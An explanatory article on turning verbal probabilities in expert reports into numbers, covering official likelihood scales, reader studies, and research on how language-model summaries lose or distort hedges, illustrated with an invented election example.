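# Using language models to turn hedged expert reports into probabilities

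## What it means to turn hedged reports into a probability

Experts who write for decision-makers mostly put their judgements in words. An intelligence analyst calls an attack "unlikely", or a consultant "cannot rule out" a coup. Such a text is a hedged report, and the words in it that express a chance are verbal probabilities. Readers of these reports often need a number, because they have to weigh the chance of an event against the cost of preparing for it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read many reports in seconds and return a percentage for any event the user names, but it is not obvious what that percentage means.

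In an invented example, a foreign ministry has three reports on whether a country's autumn election will take place on time. Report A says the election is "likely" to take place on time. Report B says there is "a realistic possibility" of postponement. Report C says the election will "probably" take place on time, and cites only Report A. An official gives all three to a model, asks for the probability that the election takes place on time, and gets 72%.

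### What the experts believe and what will happen

That 72% could be either a reported probability or a forecast. A reported probability is the chance that an expert means to convey in a report, whether or not it is right. A forecast is the best estimate of the chance of an event, given everything the forecaster knows. A single prompt can easily mix the two tasks, and the figure alone doesn't show which one the model has done.

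The difference matters because a model has knowledge of its own. Suppose its training data included news of the same government postponing its last two elections. That knowledge would improve a forecast, but letting it change the reading of Report A is an error, because the reading should reflect only what the author meant. If the model lowers its reading from 70% to 60% because of the old news, the official will think the author has more doubts than they do. An official who also remembers the postponements will then lower the figure a second time. The same belief also shifts all three readings, so the experts seem to agree with one another more than they do. Prior import is this shift of a model's reading towards what it would have believed without the report.

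In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) worded their test questions to separate a speaker's belief from the reader's own. Given a sentence such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", the person or model has to say how likely Sonia thinks rain is, whatever their own view of the weather. In June 2024, the researchers also asked ChatGPT for headlines on two passages with the same structure, each saying that scientists believe a claim is "probable". The headline had scientists "conclude" that human activities are the main driver of climate change, but for the claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it said only that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Two headlines are only an anecdote, but they show why reporting a belief should be kept separate from judging whether it is true. The cautious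 vaccine headline probably serves newspaper readers better, but it misreports what those scientists believed, because both groups chose the same word.

Some outside knowledge does belong in the reading. It helps to know that Report B's author works for a British agency, and what British agencies mean by "realistic possibility", because facts about the writer and the vocabulary bear on what the author meant. Facts about this particular election mostly don't, but the line is blurry. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, mentions evidence that the perceived base rate of an event (how often events of that kind happen) changes how people understand the words. If authors choose words the way readers interpret them, general knowledge about elections may help a little.

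Even a perfect reading of a report can produce a bad forecast, because experts can be wrong in a consistent direction. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, meaning they tended to judge false statements true. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes how he showed the second bias. Half of one group estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. People with this bias assign too high a probability to whichever statement they are given. Some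 of the difference between Reports A and B could therefore come from which outcome each author set out to assess. Correcting for this bias improves the forecast but makes the number a less accurate reading of what the author meant.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Reports often include another hedge, analytic confidence, which looks like a probability but isn't one. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) distinguishes the likelihood that a statement is true from analytic confidence, which is how sound and stable the basis for that judgement is. British analysts rate it as high, moderate or low. Anybody can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an analyst who gives a 50% chance of postponement after a single conversation with a diplomat should have low confidence in that estimate and expect to revise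 it as more information arrives.

Readers often confuse an analyst's confidence level with the likelihood of the event. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, therefore bars US agencies from putting the two in the same sentence, but the confusion persists. A paper from the US National Intelligence University, with information up to April 2019, argues that the two ideas are distinct but not fully separable, because the same factors affect both. In its fictional example, an analyst could reasonably say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but saying "almost certainly" with low confidence would make no sense, because such weak grounds can't justify a probability near 95%.

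The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, separates confidence in a finding from its likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically" and that they should give a likelihood where confidence is high or very high. Readers can therefore assume that an IPCC "likely" with no confidence level beside it rests on fairly solid grounds, but they can't assume this when a consultant writes "likely" on its own.

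For the election, "likely, with low confidence" should therefore still be read as "likely". A model that lowers 70% to 60% because of the words "low confidence" has merged the likelihood and confidence scales. Confidence matters when making the forecast, where the forecaster should give a low-confidence 70% less weight relative to whatever else they know.

### Scores, base rates and log-odds

Anyone can score a forecast once they know whether the event happened. Forecasts are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and good calibration isn't enough by itself. If nine in ten elections take place on time, someone who answers 90% for every election will be well calibrated but won't identify which elections are less likely to take place on time.

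The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose the true chance of an on-time election is 70%, and the forecaster says so. If the election goes ahead the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if not it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the average to expect is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

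A forecaster who says 90% when the chance is 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to everything. Exaggerating makes the average score worse, even though 70% of the time the event happens and the bolder forecaster scores better than one who said 70%.

Neither measure tests whether a reading matches what the author meant. If Report A's author had 70% in mind and the government then postpones the election, 70% was the correct reading, but it still gets a poor score of 0.49. Checking a reading requires the probability the author had in mind, which a hedged report doesn't state.

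Base rates come in when a forecaster asks what an expert's judgement adds. The convenient scale for this is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. A chance of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 70% is about 0.85, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60. (Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes slightly more evidence than going from 50% to 90%, which is not how the percentages look.)

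Suppose two experts with separate evidence each arrive at 70% for an on-time election. If both started from a base rate of 50%, each has found evidence in favour, worth 0.85 in log-odds. Together that makes 1.69, or about 84%. If both started from a base rate of 90%, each has found evidence against, worth −1.35. Adding both to the base rate's 2.20 gives −0.50, or about 38%, so an on-time election is unlikely even though each expert considered it likely.

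Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, describe the same puzzle without the arithmetic. An organisation receives two warnings of "middle" confidence about one cyber-attack. It should become less alarmed if both senders first thought the threat serious and then grew less worried, but more alarmed if both first saw no threat and then changed their minds. The organisation can't tell from the wording alone which of these happened. Kantor and colleagues also want every report to state whether it is an original or a descendant of an earlier one. Report C is a descendant because its author cites only Report A, so pooling the two as if they were independent would count A's evidence twice.

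### Kent and the "serious possibility"

All of this assumes that somebody can translate "likely" into a number such as 70%. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 paper by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent, is the classic account of how badly that can go. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower.

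Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 to 80 to 20. This seems to have shaken him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The board had argued over the sentence but had agreed only on its wording.

His remedy was a table. He and a colleague first wrote down eleven phrases and attached odds to each, saw that the distinctions were far too fine for the evidence they had, and started again from the numbers with five steps: "almost certain" at 93%, give or take 6; "probable" at 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" at 50%; "probably not" at 30%; and "almost certainly not" at 7%. "Possible" stayed outside the table. Kent wanted to keep it for things that an analyst could neither exclude nor put odds on, and so he banned adjectives in front of it, including "serious". (The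 phrase in Report B, "realistic possibility", is just what he was trying to stamp out.)

The table never became official in Kent's time. He blamed colleagues he called the "poets", who thought that language about human affairs could convey only a general sense and that numbers gave it a bogus precision. He admitted they had one strong point, which was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and those readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer sets it down. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey at the CIA, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, and much disagreement on other expressions.

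### Three official scales

Those who wanted hedging words tied to numbers have prevailed, at least in official guidance. US intelligence, UK intelligence and the IPCC each now publish a seven-step scale that links such words to ranges of probability.

| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK intelligence (2025) | IPCC (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
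| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
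| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The scales differ in structure as well as in numbers. The American bands touch. The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 52% has no word for it. The IPCC's bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Other bodies use different ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 paper, lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% at NATO.

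For the election, "likely" in Report A means 55–80% if its author follows the American scale and 66–100% if the author follows the IPCC's. "Probably" in Report C falls in the same band as "likely" on both intelligence scales. "Realistic possibility" appears only on the British scale, where it means a 40% to just under 50% chance of postponement. That leaves just over 50% to 60% for an on-time election, provided nobody cancels the vote outright. Many authors follow no scale at all, and for those who do, the date of the report matters. *Why don't they listen* (Omand, 2010), a set of slides from November 2010, shows a British yardstick with "realistic possibility" at 25–50%. A reader who applies today's scale to a report from that period may infer a higher probability of postponement than the author meant.

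### How readers depart from the scales

A published scale helps only if readers use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from real US intelligence reports and asked for the range of probabilities and the best estimate they thought the writers had in mind. Some participants saw only the words. Others could click through to the ICD 203 table, or hover over the phrase to see its range. The rest saw the range in brackets right after the phrase.

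With words alone, 59% of best estimates fell inside the official range. The clickable table raised that only to 64%, and fewer than half of the people who had the table ever opened it. Printing the range in brackets right next to the word raised the share to 82%, which still left nearly one best estimate in five outside the range.

Wintle and colleagues' main measure was stricter. It divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of both. The average was 32% with words alone, 39% with the table and 66% with brackets. These figures overstate the disagreement, because a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70%, which is inside the official 55–80%, scores only 40%. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) called the measure "unduly punitive" and re-analysed the data without that flaw. They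 still concluded that the agencies' current methods fail to get writers and readers to agree on what the words mean.

Readers did worse with the IPCC's scale. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, only 21% of best estimates fell inside the official range with no table, 19% with a table and 30% with brackets. The average reading of "likely" was 54%, although the official range starts at 66%. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers of such phrases tend to take high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher. Simply stretching the numbers away from 50% can't undo this, because Wintle and colleagues found the reverse for the milder words: their participants put "likely" at around 74%, well above the middle of the American band. Readers also varied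 more in how they interpreted negative phrases, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" against 13 for "likely".

Much of the variation in what a probability word means is between people. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses a given word fairly consistently but that different people mean different things by it, though other studies dispute that individuals are consistent. Translation adds further variation. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) tested 250 native speakers of five languages and found no clear one-to-one match between probability phrases across the languages. To describe a picture of a 40% chance, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 phrases available to them, and Mandarin speakers used 7.

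So human readers don't provide a single right answer for grading a model. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) instead compares models with the whole spread of human answers. The cleanest fix is for the experts to put numbers in their reports. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit tried writing the number beside the word, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first because they worried readers would think the figures were scientifically calculated, but they got used to it.

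## Extracting judgements from long reports without losing the hedges

A forty-page report on an election may have only a few sentences on whether the vote will take place on time. The first step in a pipeline that turns reports into probabilities is to extract those sentences. A model can either summarise the report or pull out its judgements one by one. Later steps usually receive only this output, so they can't recover a qualifier lost at this stage, for example when a summary changes "likely" to "will".

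So far the invented Report B has consisted of a single phrase. Suppose that the full passage, also invented, runs as follows:

> Unless the electoral commission receives its funding by the end of July, there is a realistic possibility that the government will postpone the parliamentary election by up to three months. Local elections should go ahead. We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests on one official's account. One member of our team considers postponement unlikely even without the funding.

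A model could condense this to "the government may postpone the election", which is true but loses the degree of certainty, because "may" is not on the British scale. The summary also omits the condition (no funding by July), the time limit (three months), the scope (parliament only), the low analytic confidence and the dissenting view. Omitting the condition alone can change the probability a great deal. Suppose the commission has an even chance of getting its money, and the chance of postponement is 45% without the money and 5% with it. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 5% = 25%, but a reader who never saw the condition would use 45%.

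Omissions like these are hard to catch because nothing in the summary looks wrong. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary as it is, and measures how much the change affects the probability that a language model assigns to that summary. If swapping "realistic possibility" for "remote chance" in the source makes no difference, the summary probably doesn't depend on the hedge. The result also varies with the wording of the summary, so it can flag a possible omission but doesn't measure how much of the source the summary covers.

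### Summaries that widen the claim

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models broaden the scope of a scientific finding. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The originals came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*.

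Two researchers coded each original text and summary as having a restricted or a generalised conclusion. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it referred to a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One original abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the other two.

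Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table gives the number for each model's summaries of the same abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
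| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Over all models and abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. They were 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3. Odds grow much faster than counts, and LLaMA 3.3's summaries had 89 generalised conclusions, compared with 20 in the originals. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 didn't differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was still double theirs, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the summaries were faithful.

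Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the error may prompt models to make it, but they didn't test this. *Generics in science communication*, a 2026 follow-up, raises the further possibility that models overestimate the credibility of unqualified generalisations.

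People did better than the models on the same material. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short expert summaries of medical research, and its summaries of 100 clinical articles were not significantly more likely to generalise than the articles themselves. The odds of a summary generalising were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together as for the human writers. Those writers are specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done much worse. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also found human summaries better than those by five frontier models, by a wider margin when the human summaries were new and unlikely to be in any model's training data.

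These results concern scope more than certainty. Many of the overgeneralised summaries still contained "may" or "suggests", and changing "was associated" to "is associated" is an error many scientists would let pass. In the election example, the closest equivalent would be changing "officials in two provinces expect a delay" to "officials expect a delay".

### What newer models do to certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how certain sentences sounded before and after language models rewrote them. The models paraphrased single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, rewrote them as news or simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Its judgements were closer to the average human judgement than a typical human annotator's were, though the annotators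 agreed only weakly with one another.

Larger and newer models still often changed how certain a sentence sounded. When rewriting scientific findings as news, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 of 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash of 70%. Gemini made 50% of the sentences more certain and 20% less certain, while GPT-5.4 made 15% more certain and 31% less certain. Paraphrasing a radiology report is probably closer to what a ministry wants, and on that task the three models changed the certainty of 19–27% of sentences, mostly making them more certain.

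On the scientific sentences, Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's own beliefs and how it changed the strength of a claim, although the earlier pair of headlines, in which ChatGPT strengthened one "probable" and weakened another, might suggest one. Genre habits could partly explain the changes, since science journalism tends to drop hedges and radiologists have conventions for keeping them.

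Each further rewrite can distort the hedges further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), where models retold texts to one another, places and key figures survived but hedges, quotations and qualifiers quickly dropped out. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents handing business information to one another, reports that 137 of the 146 summaries assessed at the first handover removed a manager's hedge. Scope drifted in at most 3.3% of cases, so a summary can preserve a claim's scope without preserving its uncertainty.

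Explicitly instructing a model to preserve certainty helps somewhat. Combined with instructions to keep the meaning and not invent content, it cut the share of changed sentences from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The errors also became more balanced, with models weakening claims about as often as they strengthened them. That balance helps someone averaging over hundreds of reports, but an official with three reports on one election still has a large chance of getting a distorted one.

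There is conflicting advice on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0, because this cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. In tests by Belem and colleagues, a temperature of 0 made changes in certainty more common, and most of the extra changes were increases. The first study measured scope and the second measured certainty, so both may be right. Users would have to test the setting on their own reports.

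The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* project reports that a model's summary of a paper can change with the user's attitudes and beliefs. An official who mentions expecting a postponement may therefore get a different summary of Report B from one who doesn't.

### Hedges in clinical notes

Doctors' notes are a useful comparison for expert reports because a phrase such as "possible pneumonia" expresses a specialist's judgement of one case. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a benchmark from 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 findings, each paired with the phrase that qualifies it. They sorted the phrases into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and something to check for. Three models then wrote summaries for the next clinician and plain-language versions for patients, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that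 told them to keep hedged statements hedged.

The benchmark first measures how many findings appear in the output. For those that do, it records whether the model kept the same level of certainty, made the claim definite by removing the qualifying phrase, made it more certain but not definite, or added doubt. The figures below are percentages for the clinicians' summaries.

| Model and prompt | Finding kept | Same level | Made definite | Partly strengthened | Weakened |
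|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 55 | 43 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, guarded | 68 | 63 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50 | 46 | 38 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, guarded | 62 | 63 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain | 53 | 44 | 38 | 6 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, guarded | 59 | 56 | 29 | 5 | 2 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all findings that the summaries included at their original level of certainty, which is about 24% with the plain prompt and 33–42% with the guarded one. Some of the loss is deliberate, since a summary has to leave things out. The errors in certainty are harder to justify, and nearly all of them were in the same direction. The versions for patients were worse, with only 34–39% of the included findings keeping their original level of certainty under the plain prompt.

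The exact percentages deserve some caution. Du and colleagues found the phrases with fixed rules, and reviewers judged 82% of the sampled pairs correct. About a third of the phrases are flat denials such as "no evidence of", which aren't hedges. The three models are also small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026.

In a second test, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short snippets and asked it to quote the words that signalled the uncertainty and choose one of the five levels. It chose correctly 78% of the time, though it did worst on "possible". When the same model wrote ordinary summaries, it kept the right level for only 46% of the findings that made it into them. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it looks as if models can often recognise a hedge and still drop it when writing something short and fluent. That is a good reason for a pipeline to ask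 for the hedge directly.

Summarizing a text can change the style of its hedges as well as reduce their number. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model summarize transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. The summaries contained far fewer conversational hedges, the equivalents of "maybe" and "I feel that", and slightly more formal ones such as "it is considered that". Hedging fell overall, but so did words expressing certainty, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. Still, a second model mistook 32 of the 64 misleading videos for sound ones when given the summaries, compared with 1 when given the full transcripts.

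### Dissenting views

The single analyst's disagreement in Report B is easy to lose because one sentence in a long report looks unimportant. There is little direct evidence on how models treat dissent in expert reports, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested something similar with public opinion. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten policy questions and had 18 models summarise them. To study minority views more closely, they gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them.

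A model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small number of minority opinions doesn't explain the gaps.

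These differences are modest, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters. The bigger worry for hedged reports is that people who saw themselves as a minority often wrote in uncertain terms, such as "I'm not sure", which the researchers think made their views easier to overlook. A cautious dissenting analyst could be overlooked both for being in the minority and for hedging. However, a formal dissent in an intelligence report usually has a clear label, unlike a citizen's comment.

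### A record for each judgement

The alternative to a free summary is structured extraction, in which the model fills in a form for every judgement it finds. For Report B's main judgement, the invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The government will postpone the parliamentary election |
| Exact hedge | "a realistic possibility" |
| Condition | "Unless the electoral commission receives its funding by the end of July" |
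| Time limit | "by up to three months" |
| Scope | Parliamentary election only |
| Analytic confidence | "low confidence" |
| Source of the judgement | "one official's account" |
| Report and date | Report B, British agency, 3 June 2026 |
| Dissent | One team member; see separate record |

The record contains no percentage because choosing one is a separate step. The date helps with that step because the British scale has changed over the years. The source field helps show whether two reports rest on the same evidence.

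The extraction instructions can follow the medical prompt in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026), which requires that "every non-empty field must be directly supported by the source text" and forbids the model to infer or normalise anything. The ban on normalising matters here because a model that changes "realistic possibility" to "possible" loses the British probability range for the original phrase. If Report A gives no analytic confidence, that field should stay empty.

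*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that labelled fields protect a hedge. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. A model then had to fit each note and seven irrelevant ones into 25 or 12 words in total. Another model judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, appeared with its qualification, or was missing.

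Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification 30% of the time when it was in labelled fields and 14% of the time when it was in brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% of the time with fields and 41% with brackets. Kwon then wrote 60 more claims, published a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku, where the advantage of fields was again nearly 16 points. Padding the bracketed version didn't help. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences worked about as well as the fields, so being explicit seems to matter more than the format.

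The word limits were extremely tight, and Kwon reports only a small effect when the limits are looser. The experiment also started from short notes that already contained the right information. It therefore shows that a labelled hedge survives later shortening better, but gives little evidence about whether a model fills in the record correctly from forty pages. Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification in most cases, so it is sensible to pass the records on whole rather than summarise them again.

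Finding all the judgements may be harder than preserving their hedges. Wake and colleagues also had a model copy out the relevant sentences word for word, which left the rate of hedging statistically unchanged. But in the eight videos they checked by hand, the model found only 23% of the medically relevant sentences. Rambling video transcripts are harder to search than an intelligence report with a section headed "Key judgements", and a stronger model would presumably find more. Still, it can be hard to tell from a neat set of records that most of the judgements are missing. When the full report fits into the model's input, it should be included alongside the records.

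Forms can lose uncertainty too, especially when they offer only a few answers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a fixed format can pass on a decision without the doubts behind it, so that a near-tie looks the same as a confident choice. In *EAIR*, errors about the status of a decision most often began at a customer record that allowed only four values. The hedge field should therefore hold the author's own words rather than a choice of high, medium or low.

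Conflicting judgements should be recorded separately. Kwon found that several of the claims for which fields did worst had conflicting sources, so two views had to share one slot. Kwon didn't test a fix, but the obvious one is to give the dissenting analyst in Report B a second record, with "unlikely" as the hedge and "even without the funding" as the condition.

Records are also easier to check than prose. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) reports that lists of hedging words caught only about half of the hedges and attributions in a text, because there are endless ways to express doubt. If each record includes a verbatim quotation, a simple program can at least confirm that the quoted words appear in the report. A person or a second model still has to check that the quotation belongs to the recorded claim, and search the report for judgements that have no record.

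Those checks should come before anything else uses the records. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), researchers planted a wrong name in messages that models were passing along. The error survived three more handovers in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, and in 97% of those using JSON, a common way to store labelled fields. A record that wrongly gives Report B's hedge as "likely" would probably reach the final calculation as reliably as a correct one.

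## Putting numbers on words such as likely and possible

The invented election records now contain the exact wording of each hedge but no percentages: "likely" from Report A, "a realistic possibility" from Report B and "probably" from Report C. A pipeline can convert each hedge to a percentage using the issuing body's scale, a table of how people interpret such words on average, or a model's estimate based on the phrase and its sentence.

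### Scale, table or context

If a report follows an official scale for words such as "likely", the conversion should start with that scale, because it is the best evidence of what the author was supposed to mean. A simple program can look up the probability range for a phrase, and an official can check it in seconds. But a scale covers only a handful of phrases, and authors don't always follow it.

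*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged earlier surveys into a table of average human readings for 115 phrases, including 0.655 for "likely", 0.682 for "probable" and 0.198 for "unlikely". Each entry is fixed, whatever probability the language model running the pipeline would assign to the event. Some entries are odd. "Quite likely" is higher than "likely", but "quite probable" is lower than "probable". "Absolutely certain" is lower than "certain", and "possible" appears twice, at 0.464 and 0.520. The surveys used different people and different answer formats (one had a seven-point scale, which Duan and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1), so a difference of a few hundredths between two phrases means very little.

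A fixed table also ignores what the sentence is about. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express uncertainty, cites experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher chance when the consequences were more severe, even when base rates were equal. "Likely" may therefore need a different number in a sentence about a coup than in one about rain.

A model can take the sentence into account and handle phrases that no table lists. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,622 hedged answers to factual questions, such as "I guess the answer is ...". On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's scores typically missed the average human rating by about 13.5 points (a mean squared error of 183). A much smaller model that the researchers trained on human ratings typically missed by about 7 points (a mean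 squared error of 51). Both errors would probably be larger if measured against ordinary readers' ratings. The researchers kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings they collected, partly by discarding those far from the average for that level of confidence, so the remaining raters agree more than ordinary readers would.

When a language model interprets a hedge in context, its own beliefs about the claim can influence the probability it gives, as Belem and colleagues found in their tests. The author's scale is the sensible first choice if there is one. Otherwise, the model can estimate the probability from context, with the table of word probabilities as a check. If the table gives 0.66 for "likely" and the model returns 0.45, somebody should look at the sentence.

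### Why a range is safer than one number

Suppose the ministry will pay for a contingency plan if the chance of an on-time election is below 65%. "Likely" on the American scale means 55–80%, so the ministry can't decide from the word alone. It can see this uncertainty if the pipeline passes on "70%, could be 55 to 80" rather than just "70%".

For some words, the average matches hardly anyone's interpretation. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that one group of people reads "possible" as close to 0% and another reads it as close to 50%, while the average is 37%.

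*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), which studied radiologists' wording as well as models', therefore represents each phrase as a distribution. "Maybe" and "exactly equal probability" can both centre on 50%, but "maybe" has a much wider spread. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do the same for whole statements, where several hedges may interact. They use a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is

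α / (α + β),

and the sum α + β measures how closely readers agree. With α = 7 and β = 3 the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14. With α = 70 and β = 30 the mean is still 0.7, but the standard deviation is under 0.05.

Yeh and colleagues built their list of hedges from language models' ratings, so those curves show how much models agree with one another, and people may agree less. A Beta curve also can't have one peak near 0 and another near 50%, so for "possible" it is better to keep the individual readings.

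### How models read the bare words

Petridis and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of probability words with no event attached. They gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 for each. Each model answered ten times per expression. The human benchmark came from Mosteller and Youtz, who in 1990 pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions.

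On average the models put the words in the same order as people do, and they hardly varied on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between they tended to give higher numbers than people. "Possible" had the largest gap, at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. It was also the word on which models disagreed most with one another. (Some of that gap depends on the benchmark, since Duan and colleagues' table puts the human average for "possible" at 46.)

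We can work out the size of the shift for other words from what Petridis and colleagues report about opposites. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the words were exact opposites, but they add up to 85 for people and about 96 for models. The models are therefore about 11 points higher over the pair, or about 5 points per word on average. The same calculation gives about 4 points per word for "probable" and "improbable", and just over 1 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". Negative words may have shifted more than positive ones, by an average of 2 points, but the difference was only borderline significant.

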